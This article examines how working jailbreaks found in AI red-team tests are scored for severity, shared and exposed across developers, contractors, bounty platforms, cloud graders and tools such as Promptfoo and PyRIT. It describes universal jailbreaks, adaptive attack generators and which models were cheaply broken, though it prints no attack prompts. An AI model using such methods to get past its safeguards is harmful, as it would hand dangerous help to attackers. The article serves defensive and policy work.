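# Confidentiality of Vulnerabilities Found in AI Evaluations

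## Jailbreaks and the parties that take part in testing

The confidentiality of vulnerabilities found in AI evaluations concerns who may see, keep and share a working method that a tester has found for bypassing an AI model's safeguards. Keeping these methods confidential is complicated because developers seldom test alone. One company may write the attacks while others run the model on their servers, score its answers or store the record. Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security, which has dealt with a similar problem in ordinary software for decades.

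### Safeguards

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn much in training that would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. A safeguard is a measure that keeps such help from users. Developers layer several safeguards so that an attacker who gets past one still faces another. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a note on the company's GPT-6 Astra model, lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers that work alongside it, and offline detection of misuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts access controls, which limit who may use a model and for what, as a further layer.

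Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that screens the user's requests and the model's answers and can stop the exchange. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, describes a fast classifier that picks out messages about biology or cybersecurity and sends them to a slower reasoning model, which blocks any answer that falls into a high-risk category. Other classifiers track patterns in the model's internal activity while it writes and, in higher-risk uses, hold the text back until a check is complete. Monitoring covers longer periods, and an account that repeatedly triggers alerts may get a deeper automated review, in some cases a human review, and may lose access.

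Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes let harmful ones through, and the developer has to choose which error it prefers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably innocent requests that the company deliberately blocks so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model, and accepted that it would annoy some users.

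Any measure of robustness to jailbreaks depends on which safeguards were switched on during the test. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI ran those tests without the classifiers and used prompts that attacker models had written to get past its previous models. The remaining 8.5% is therefore not an estimate of how often a user of the finished product would get dangerous help.

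### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Jailbreaks vary greatly in how much they unlock. In Anthropic's description, a minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers but only into the safety margin, where harm is unlikely. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviours, and OpenAI says the attacker does not have to redesign it for each new request.

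There is less agreement on how broadly a jailbreak must work to be called "universal." *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), applies the term to added text that draws forbidden answers across many requests, potentially in unrelated subjects. Testers also use it for jailbreaks that work across requests within one subject. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found what it called a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged for the test.

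In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's red-teaming work, Xander Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for repeatedly getting harmful and accurate information. A serious misuse project needs many such answers, not just a single toxic reply. Confidentiality matters most for jailbreaks of this kind because people can share them, and someone who receives one may need much less skill than the person who worked it out.

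Developers have made these recipes harder to find. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to CNAS, testers in January 2026 found no universal jailbreak for an Anthropic defence in more than 1,700 hours of red teaming and 198,000 attempts, though they did find narrower ones. Yet UK AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, and its jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours to develop.

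Results from the second half of 2026 are also mixed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, put four leading models through the same test. Breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 apiece, whereas the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks. However, days later, Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's head, Gleave, wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks. When OpenAI searched for new techniques against GPT-6 Astra, it also found jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), and it added mitigations. Anthropic considers full robustness "probably impossible" for any model. If that is right, testers will keep producing working jailbreaks, at a rising cost, and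 someone will have to keep them secure.

### One automated test, step by step

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its attacker. Human experts still do part of the work, but software now makes most of the attempts.

An automated test starts from a list of things the model should refuse. For each item, an attack generator (a tool or another AI model) writes a prompt and sends it to the target, the model under test. The target answers or refuses. A grader, who may be a person or a model, then judges whether the answer gives real help towards the forbidden goal. The test software may return the grader's score to the attack generator, which revises its prompt and tries again. The prompt, answer and score go into a log.

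Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a working attack generator, a language model without safeguards that is instructed to imitate a human red teamer. It can call the target up to 400 times. It is notified of each block and can return to an earlier point to try something else. Each task runs in an isolated computing environment and has a concrete goal, so an automated check can confirm whether the attack achieved anything, and no one has to judge from the wording of an answer.

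Text-only answers are harder to grade because a model can sound compliant without saying anything useful. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covered 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and generated hundreds of thousands of attempts. A panel of three grader models then re-examined every apparent success and decided by majority vote. This is sensible practice, but it means that the attacks that worked get the most readers. Both Claude models resisted most of the attacks. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies accounted for most of the remaining weakness, while one family of attacks that disguised requests in fixed ways almost always failed.

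An attacker's persistence matters as much as its ability to adapt. In one of OpenAI's tests, the attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the model would pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 37% for *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000. An adaptive attacker builds on earlier replies, so real attempts are not independent, and this tends to lower the model's chance of passing.

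Developers put effort into automating the search for jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI devoted more than 700,000 GPU-hours (a standardized measure of hours of work by one AI chip) to an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The log from such a large search can contain a few working jailbreaks among many failures, along with scores that show which ones worked.

### The organisations behind the steps

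The evaluation supply chain is all the organisations whose software, models, servers or staff take part in a test. The central one is the model developer, which builds the safeguards and is normally the only party able to repair them. The developer can also test with internal access. OpenAI's own red teamers could read the internal policies behind Astra's safeguards and its chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. They found new jailbreaks, while four private red-teaming firms with less access found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

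The target may run on the developer's own servers or a cloud host's. Anthropic, for instance, offers Fable 5 both directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

A tool vendor supplies the attack generator or the framework that runs the test. The security company Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker, Shade, against Fable 5.1, and Anthropic notes that the tool's training material includes attack techniques from a Gray Swan platform called the Arena. If the grader is a commercial model, its provider also becomes a party, and when the model runs on the provider's servers (a cloud grader), the attacks and answers must be sent there for scoring. A logging service may then store the record. The grading-model provider and the logging service may have no interest in jailbreaks, because they sell general-purpose services and handle a red-team test like any other customer's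 traffic.

Contractors supply testers as well as software. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, which spent roughly 74 hours testing and sent over 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs, which ran over 6,700 prompts. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that Fable 5.1 had not produced a working end-to-end attack by itself in any of them. Anthropic also recruits crowd workers for adversarial testing through data-work platforms, which puts one more company between the tester and the developer.

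Outsiders with no contract can take part through a bug bounty, a programme that pays for reports of flaws. A platform such as HackerOne receives the reports on the developer's behalf. These platforms can also host unpaid programmes, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic's channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is one.

The last group is government institutes, chiefly UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They now have a standing role. UK AISI began red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI describes the work as an ongoing collaboration not tied to any single launch. According to CNAS's account of Anthropic's model card, UK AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days.

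One company can hold several of these roles. Amazon hosts Fable 5 for its cloud customers. Its researchers also found the bypass that led to the model's suspension in June 2026, and it is now helping Anthropic draft a common scale of jailbreak severity. A rule that grants or denies access by type of organisation would be hard to apply to Amazon.

### Seeing a finding, being told of it and being free to pass it on

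A successful attack gives the tester a finding, which consists of the method, the exact prompt, the model's output, the success rate and the fact that the attack worked. The developer needs this material to fix the vulnerability. Anthropic, for example, used the Amazon report to train a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Attackers want the same material. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks.

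It matters who knows about a finding, and Anthropic's draft severity scale includes this in its score. A technique that is already public gets the highest score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero, and Anthropic rates less discoverable techniques as less severe. The same jailbreak can therefore become more severe without any change in the model, because more people know about it.

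How long a finding stays confidential also matters. A finding is most dangerous before the developer fixes the weakness, and outsiders cannot always tell when the fix is complete. After OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times, UK AISI was unable to verify the final version, according to The Decoder. A finding also remains useful to the developer after the fix. OpenAI reruns known jailbreaks against its new models to make sure that old weaknesses have not returned, so it has a reason to keep those jailbreaks.

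A party may be able to see a finding, be told about it, or be free to tell others about it, and discussions of confidentiality often treat these as the same thing. Whether a party can see a finding depends on its technical access. If an engineer at a logging service can open a file that contains a working jailbreak, the jailbreak is exposed even if the engineer never opens the file. A party is told about a finding when someone deliberately shares all or part of it. For example, OpenAI asks its outside testers to submit the full course of an attack so that it can reproduce the result. Whether a party is free to tell others depends on contracts and law, and has little to do with how much that party knows.

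Any of these can occur without the others. CNAS recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic described the report against Fable 5 as resting only on "verbal evidence", which suggests that Anthropic had heard of a finding it could not yet examine. The public knows from OpenAI's system card that new jailbreaks of Astra were found, but the details useful to attackers stay in an internal report. A researcher who submits a jailbreak to OpenAI's bounty programme for biological and similar risks knows the finding in full but may not tell anyone else without OpenAI's consent. The programme's terms, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, place "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids passing on what one has learned.

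## What a finding contains and how its severity is graded

OpenAI's bounty terms apply one confidentiality rule to everything a tester holds, but a finding has at least six parts: the general method, the exact prompt, the model's output, the target and its version, the success rate, and the fact that a jailbreak exists. Different people need different parts, and some parts do far more damage than others when they spread.

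### The parts of a finding

The general method is the idea behind an attack, without the exact wording of the prompt. A developer's safeguards team needs it because a filter that blocks one prompt may not block others that use the same method. Some reporting channels provide no way to submit it. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons in Google's product, they could flag a harmful answer but could not describe the technique behind it. A method also stays useful to attackers for a long time, because a skilled person can use it to write new prompts after the developer has blocked the original, though the skill required limits how many people can exploit it.

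The exact prompt is much easier to use, since the user only has to paste it into a chat window. CNAS therefore ranks an openly published prompt above an openly published technique in its proposal for grading how far a jailbreak has spread. The developer needs the prompt to reproduce the attack and check that the fix holds, and outside testers need it to confirm the fix independently. Under its bug bounty rules, Anthropic doesn't reward reports that lack enough detail to reproduce the problem. A leaked prompt becomes less dangerous once the developer blocks it, at least on that model.

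The output can stay dangerous indefinitely, because instructions for a weapon still work after the developer has fixed the model that wrote them. Graders have to read the output to judge whether it gives real help. Other readers often need only a redacted version, such as the one Barton-Cooper sent to xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025 as evidence that its model had given guidance on building a chemical weapon. In cybersecurity, the output may reveal a flaw in another company's software. If the flaw is new, the software's maintainers need to know about it urgently, but they don't need the jailbreak.

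An output is also hard to judge without the request that led to it. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) therefore recommend scoring the user's request and the model's response separately. Together, the two scores show how serious a finding is.

The target and version matter most to whoever decides what to do about a finding. After Amazon's researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. A government official who knew only that Fable 5 had produced an exploit would probably have judged the case more serious than an official who also had this comparison. The target's name alone gives an attacker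 little more than a place to start.

The success rate helps developers and outside testers verify a fix. It also helps an attacker decide whether a technique is worth the effort, but it is of little use without the technique.

Policymakers and the public most need to know that a jailbreak exists, and this is the least technical part of a finding. Attackers can learn from it that a search can succeed, but this adds little when Anthropic has stated that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks. A more specific statement, such as that testers found a universal jailbreak of a particular model in six hours, gives attackers a better idea of where to focus their effort.

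The parts of a finding therefore need different kinds of confidentiality. The prompt can be disclosed once the developer has fixed the weakness and checked the fix. The most harmful outputs may need permanent protection, while the bare fact that a weakness exists can often be disclosed early. Similarly, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let an NDA cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but would allow researchers to describe their work at a high level after a fix or a set period. The method is harder to handle because a high-level description may be enough for an expert to rebuild the attack. Whether it is safe to release depends on how much of the method the fix has blocked.

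### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

Most proposals for handling jailbreaks borrow from software security, so it matters how closely jailbreaks resemble software flaws. Log4Shell is a convenient example of such a flaw. It let an attacker run code on someone else's server through Log4j, a logging tool that Java applications use worldwide. According to Beraud's *Log4Shell* (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave it the maximum severity score of 10.

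A conventional software vulnerability such as Log4Shell can be identified precisely. Rapid7, a security company, lists its identifier (CVE-2021-44228), the affected versions (2.14.1 and earlier) and the release with a fix (2.15.0, on December 10, 2021). A jailbreak can't be traced to a faulty line of code. CNAS explains that a model learns from its training data an approximate boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer, and that a jailbreak gets it to answer a request it should refuse. People may also disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. When a researcher publicly claimed one against Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that coaxing a model past its conversational refusals did not qualify, and that a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity.

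Jailbreaks are also harder to reproduce reliably than software flaws, which usually behave the same way each time under the same conditions. A model may refuse a prompt once and answer it on the next try, and the developer can change the safeguards on its servers between attempts. A jailbreak report therefore needs a success rate and a date as well as a prompt. Even a small remaining success rate can matter to an attacker who keeps trying, though the answers that get through may be of little use. Anthropic said the few answers that its repaired filter for Fable 5 missed might not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

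Developers can usually do something about a reported jailbreak. The developer of a hosted model can change the safeguards for everyone at once, while a software vendor has to persuade its customers to install an update. But changing the safeguards can also affect harmless requests. Anthropic's repair made Fable 5 refuse more of them during routine coding and debugging.

Fixing a software bug generally leaves bugs of the same type in other programs. After a jailbreak is fixed, a variant of the same attack may still work even on the same model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a 2026 newsletter essay, compares jailbreaks with SQL injection, a family of attacks that insert commands into a database through ordinary input. These attacks persist despite decades of individual fixes. Language models take natural language as input, which makes it even harder to distinguish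 an attack from legitimate use.

Jailbreaks can carry over between separately trained models, including from small open models to leading commercial ones, as CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes. A flaw in Log4j, by contrast, affected every product that contained Log4j, and vendors could at least check their products for Log4j.

These differences help explain why developers handle the two kinds of report separately. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws in the company's computer systems, excludes adversarial testing of its models.

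### Whether developers can patch jailbreaks

Google has argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who report this position, reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. If they are right, a short period of secrecy has a purpose because a private report can lead to a repair within weeks, whereas on Google's view the report gives the developer little to act on soon.

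There is good evidence that a single report can be enough for a developer to block a particular technique quickly. The US government acted on the Amazon report on June 12, 2026, and Anthropic had a new filter against the reported technique ready by June 30. This does not show that the filter stopped every related attack.

Some defences aim at a whole class of attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype filter that withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to find a universal jailbreak, but refused far too many harmless requests. A revised version was about as robust in synthetic tests and raised the refusal rate by only 0.38%. Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025 also lists "rapid response" as a standing part of the company's plan and includes a section on its effectiveness.

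FAR.AI's comparison of four models bears more directly on Google's argument, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two that were easily broken. FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards alongside the results. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the standard consists entirely of defences that other developers already use. Gleave heads FAR.AI, so this evidence comes from one side of the dispute. Still, it suggests that the worst performers are weak partly because they have not adopted existing defences, and that they could improve without waiting for new research.

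Google's view is stronger on the general problem. Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can be robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof does not address how quickly a developer can block a known technique or how hard it can make finding the next one. Both sides can therefore be right, since developers can often patch a reported jailbreak quickly but will not run out of jailbreaks to patch. This supports keeping particular prompts and techniques confidential until a set date, but it gives no reason to hide the general weakness until someone solves it.

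### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software vendors and their customers have long shared a severity scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers only cybersecurity. It developed the draft with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work with its strongest models. The levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below.

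The severity level depends on scores on four axes. One axis, capability gain, measures how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with tools already available. The top score, 4, is for output that matches a domain expert's or greatly speeds up an expert's work, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if the model mixes good answers with bad ones and the attacker needs expertise to tell them apart. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is graded CJS-0.

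Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability gets zero. Ease of weaponization depends on how much effort and skill an attacker who already has the recipe needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Anthropic points out that this refers to skill with language models, while capability gain refers to skill in hacking, so a finding can score high on one and low on the other.

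The fourth axis, discoverability, is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes three tiers. The top tier covers public techniques, the middle tier covers those that a standard red-team effort would find, and the bottom tier covers those that are confidential or need specialist work to find.

Adding the four scores gives an initial level. Assessors may raise it if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise the level. The jailbreak may have produced something alarming in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit a basic capability of the model that will take a long time to patch. Or it may combine with other unfixed findings into something worse.

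The draft's appendix applies the scale to three examples in which someone jailbreaks an imagined model into finding Log4Shell. Two are set in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool or model could find the flaw, and the jailbreak is rated severe. The third uses a present-day model. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is rated CJS-0. The model behaves the same way in all three examples, so the rating differs only because of the tools available to everyone else.

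Comparing a jailbreak with what attackers can already do seems sensible, and Anthropic used this comparison to argue that the Amazon report was less serious than it first appeared. But the grade then depends on someone testing what other current models can do. An assessor who does not know this may rate the capability gain too high or too low.

### CNAS's axes and other scales

CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days earlier, in June 2026, to help the US government decide how to respond to a jailbreak. Three of them closely match Anthropic's.

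| What the axis measures | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak releases | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests on which it works | Breadth | Universality |
| Effort needed to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Length and autonomy of the task | No separate axis | Depth |
| Who can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single exchange from one that lasts through a long conversation or a long autonomous task. Resilient Cyber objects to Anthropic's criteria because the same technique is a much bigger problem in a model with access to a company's production systems than in a customer-service chatbot, and the CJS score does not capture the difference. CNAS's axes only partly address this objection, because they describe how long the jailbreak lasts but not what the model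 is connected to.

The diffusion axis has more levels than the discoverability axis. It runs from a single sophisticated team, to moderately capable groups that share methods, to the technique being published openly, and then the prompt. CNAS gives no formula for combining its axes, so officials would have to weigh them case by case.

Other scales use different criteria. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a jailbreak higher if it affects many models and vendors, or if an attacker can easily redirect it to new subjects. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, has reached version 0.8 of a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating modelled on CVSS that covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, *New framework grades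 AI jailbreaks*, 2026). Resilient Cyber had warned in the summer that the worst outcome would be a separate scale for every developer and regulator.

### Whether secrecy should lower the score

Both Anthropic and CNAS treat a jailbreak as worse when more people can get hold of it. Suppose a contractor spends months looking for a jailbreak and finds a single prompt that gets expert-level help with many kinds of cyberattack, usually at the first try. While the contractor keeps the prompt confidential, discoverability adds nothing to its total score, which is the sum of its scores for capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization. If someone then posts the prompt online, discoverability adds its full value, and the CJS level goes up if the earlier total was close enough to the next level.

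The stages in between are harder to score. The contractor may have sent the prompt to a cloud grader and stored it with a logging service, and each copy makes a leak more likely. Because discoverability has only three tiers, it may well stay at zero until the prompt becomes public and then jump, without reflecting the earlier rise in risk.

Anthropic's wording also seems to allow either zero or full marks for an easy jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. A technique can score zero because it takes months of specialist work to find or because a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but one that is very easy to find is meant to get full marks, as if it were already public. Full marks would be the safer reading, since the reporter's silence doesn't stop someone else from finding the jailbreak.

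The score also depends on which part of the finding spreads. It tends to rise if the prompt spreads. If the output spreads, and it is a software flaw that every scanner soon detects, the capability gain for that flaw drops to zero, as in the Log4Shell example. A broad jailbreak would keep its score because it still helps with other attacks, but a jailbreak that was useful only for finding that flaw would fall to CJS-0.

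The argument for counting secrecy when grading severity is that Anthropic wants to use the scale to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe class, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. If a developer has two equally powerful jailbreaks to fix and one is already on social media, it should start with the public one.

But the same score is a poor guide to how carefully people should guard a finding. That depends on the harm a leak would cause, which the score understates if it is lower because the finding has not leaked yet. A logging service that applied weaker protection to lower-rated findings could therefore give the weakest protection to those whose low rating depended on secrecy. Developers who grade reports about their own models also have an incentive to keep findings secret, because secrecy lowers the severity score. Assessors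 could use their discretion to raise the level, but the draft does not list the damage from a possible leak among its examples.

Software security scores a flaw's severity separately from its likelihood of being exploited. Log4Shell has a CVSS severity score of 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. In February 2024, Log4Shell's EPSS score was about 0.976, higher than for almost any other published flaw, according to Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied*. The two are scored separately partly because CVSS worked badly on its own. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing what to fix by CVSS severity did no better than choosing at random, and notes that the US government's cybersecurity agency has since dropped CVSS as the basis for its repair deadlines.

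That record supports collecting information about exposure but keeping it out of the severity score. A jailbreak report could give one figure for how much damage an attacker could do with the technique and another for how easily an attacker could get it now. The first figure would determine how closely everyone in the evaluation supply chain must guard the finding, and both together would determine how urgently the developer must fix it. The second figure would need a date, and someone would have to revise it whenever another party gained access.

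## Who can see a finding while it is being made

Other parties usually gain access to a finding while the test is running, because the test software sends them attacks and answers to process. This exposes the finding to every company whose servers handle the successful attack, even if no employee reads it. A tester can usually work out where its data goes but can seldom find out who has looked at it, so it is easier to control which companies receive the data than who reads it.

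The documentation for Promptfoo, a free open-source tool for testing AI applications, lists what each part of a test sends and to whom. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool by March 2026.

### What leaves the tester's machine

Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* divides a red-team test into three operations: test generation, target evaluation (sending the attacks and collecting the answers) and result grading. Promptfoo describes target evaluation as "always local", meaning only that the software runs locally, and the attacks still go to whichever company hosts the target. Generation and grading can run on the tester's computers, on a model provider's servers or on Promptfoo's.

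Promptfoo's servers generate the test prompts and grade the responses if the tester has no usable ChatGPT login and supplies no OpenAI API key, a credential that lets software use OpenAI's models at the account holder's expense. To generate prompts, the servers receive a description of the application, the test settings and the user's email address. To grade, they receive the prompt, the target's response and the grading criteria, which together can contain a complete jailbreak.

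By default, Promptfoo does not collect model weights, files or keys stored on the tester's machine. But if the tester pastes a password or access token into the form that sets up the target, Promptfoo receives that too. Anyone who could read both the token and the attack might be able to repeat the attack on the tester's application.

If testers use their own OpenAI key, generation and grading run through their OpenAI account, and Promptfoo's servers usually receive only usage data. Testers can also choose another provider, though Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* warns that some, such as Anthropic, may disable accounts that generate harmful test cases. In either case, the finding still leaves the tester's organization, but it goes to a model provider instead of Promptfoo, under whatever terms the tester has with that provider.

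Some parts of Promptfoo work only on the company's servers, even when the tester has a key. They include all the plugins (modules that write attacks for one type of harm) for harmful content, which covers chemical and biological weapons and cybercrime. They also include many of the strategies (modules that rework an attack to make it more likely to succeed), among them two of the three that Promptfoo applies by default. A tester who adds a key and changes nothing else may therefore still depend on Promptfoo's servers for part of the attack.

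Other settings can also send data to Promptfoo when the tester does not expect it. Remote generation is on by default for anyone logged in to Promptfoo's cloud service. Promptfoo's documentation is inconsistent about the setting that selects a different provider. It controls both generation and grading according to *Red team Configuration*, but only grading according to *Configuring Inference*, with Promptfoo still generating the attacks. A tester who relied on the first description when the second was correct would send Promptfoo material meant for the other provider.

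Testers can switch off Promptfoo's remote generation, but they then lose the remote-only plugins. Promptfoo warns that the switch "is not a network isolation guarantee". It doesn't stop usage reporting, licence checks, the sharing of results or synchronisation with Promptfoo's cloud, and it doesn't affect any outside model the tester has chosen. A second switch covers only red-team generation.

Promptfoo's *Security Policy* usually treats data that still reaches one of the company's servers after a tester has disabled that route as a privacy or correctness bug, not a breach of a security boundary. Its *Frequently asked questions* advises anyone who needs strict isolation to combine local models with controls on outgoing network traffic. A firewall under the tester's control would also block data that a wrong setting would otherwise let out.

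Promptfoo sells an on-premises enterprise version that runs entirely inside the customer's network, with its own models for every plugin. The company says this version sends no data to external servers. It can also run air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks, but then it can test only models hosted on the same network.

### Telemetry and local records

Promptfoo's telemetry, the usage data it reports to its maker, covers the commands a tester runs and the types of plugin, strategy and check they use. It may also include a user ID and an email address. It excludes prompts, responses, generated tests, provider keys and full configuration files, so it can't give anyone a working jailbreak. It could still reveal that a particular person is testing whether a model will help with chemical weapons, which some testers may want to keep private.

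When a user turns telemetry off, Promptfoo records the opt-out, and this record may include the user's ID and email address so that the company can measure how many people opt out.

Promptfoo stores results on the tester's own machine by default, but colleagues may be able to see them there. The *Security Policy* explains that the tool's local web page treats any person or program that can connect to it as authorized. Temporary files from different projects can also mix if the projects run under the same user account. The company recommends using separate accounts or containers (isolated software environments) for sensitive projects and making the web page reachable only from the machine itself. Reports that a tester shares online can contain the prompts, outputs and settings needed to reproduce a result.

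In red teaming with Promptfoo, a tester with no key sends every graded attack to the company. Promptfoo's project page advertises that evaluations run "100% locally" and that prompts never leave the user's machine. That can be true of an ordinary evaluation with a local model, but it is misleading for red teaming.

### Why a grader can learn more than an attack generator

Companies that take part in the same test can learn very different amounts from it. Suppose a hosted generator writes 1,000 prompts in one batch and receives no feedback, and five of the prompts work. The company that runs the generator has all five but can't tell which they are. To find them, it would have to run the batch against the target and grade the answers itself.

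A grader sees the criteria, which specify what the target should refuse; the response, which shows that it didn't refuse; and the prompt, which shows how to reproduce the failure. A service that grades the whole test can also calculate the success rate. It may lack only a general description of the method, though an expert could often infer this from several successful prompts. A grader that receives only the last exchange of a long conversation sees less of the finding, because the earlier messages may be essential to the attack.

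Iterative attacks remove most of this difference. The generator needs feedback on the target's last response to improve the next prompt, and Promptfoo confirms that hosted multi-turn generation may receive the target's responses or the conversation history. Even a score without the response can reveal a finding, because the generator already has the prompt. If the attack stops at its first success, the company running the generator can also guess that the last prompt worked.

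Iterative attacks tend to be more productive than other kinds, as in the red-team study of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. A company that runs a hosted generator is therefore most likely to learn the outcomes of the tests that are most likely to produce a serious finding.

For attacks written in a single batch, a tester who can run only generation or grading in-house should choose grading. *Configuring Inference* describes this arrangement, in which Promptfoo writes the attacks and the tester's own model judges the answers. Promptfoo then has the candidate attacks but not the results. If the tester instead generates attacks locally and uses a cloud grader, the outside company receives the finding. For iterative attacks, the tester has to run both operations in-house to keep the outcome from the tool vendor.

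The target's host handles every prompt and answer, but it doesn't receive the grading criteria and may not know that a test is taking place. A successful jailbreak may not trigger an alert, because it has gotten past the safeguards. The failed attempts around it are more likely to trigger alerts, and a reviewer who investigates them could find the successful jailbreak.

### Defaults in other testing tools

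PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework for AI red teaming, leaves most of these choices to the tester. According to Microsoft's documentation, the tester supplies the attacking model and the scorer, so a finding reaches an outside generator or grader only if the tester selects one. PyRIT automatically saves prompts to a database as it sends them. Microsoft's *Memory* lists three places for that database. One is temporary memory, which most of the example notebooks use and which is cleared when the program ends. The others are a file on disk and Azure SQL, a database service in Microsoft's cloud. A tester who runs every model locally could therefore still expose the findings to Microsoft by choosing Azure SQL.

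Microsoft also offers a packaged service built on PyRIT, the AI Red Teaming Agent, which was still labeled a preview in the documentation for Microsoft's older portal. Microsoft provides the starting prompts, a model trained to simulate attacks, and the evaluators that score each pair of attack and response. Testers can log their findings in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. According to Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud*, the cloud version runs on Microsoft's servers and accepts only targets deployed through Foundry or Azure OpenAI. Microsoft can therefore be the host, attack generator, grader and store in the same test, which keeps the number of parties low but lets Microsoft see nearly everything.

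Microsoft's scripting tool GenAIScript uses Promptfoo for its red-team tests but turns off Promptfoo's remote red-team generation by default. A tester who keeps GenAIScript's default settings therefore shares less with Promptfoo than one who installs Promptfoo directly and supplies no key. The tested model's answers still go to a cloud grader, because grading requires a model from OpenAI or Azure OpenAI.

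Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, has an experimental red-team feature. By default, it uses a Claude model in Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for running models, to judge whether attacks succeeded. A tester who keeps this default sends the evidence of a successful attack to Amazon, even if the target runs elsewhere.

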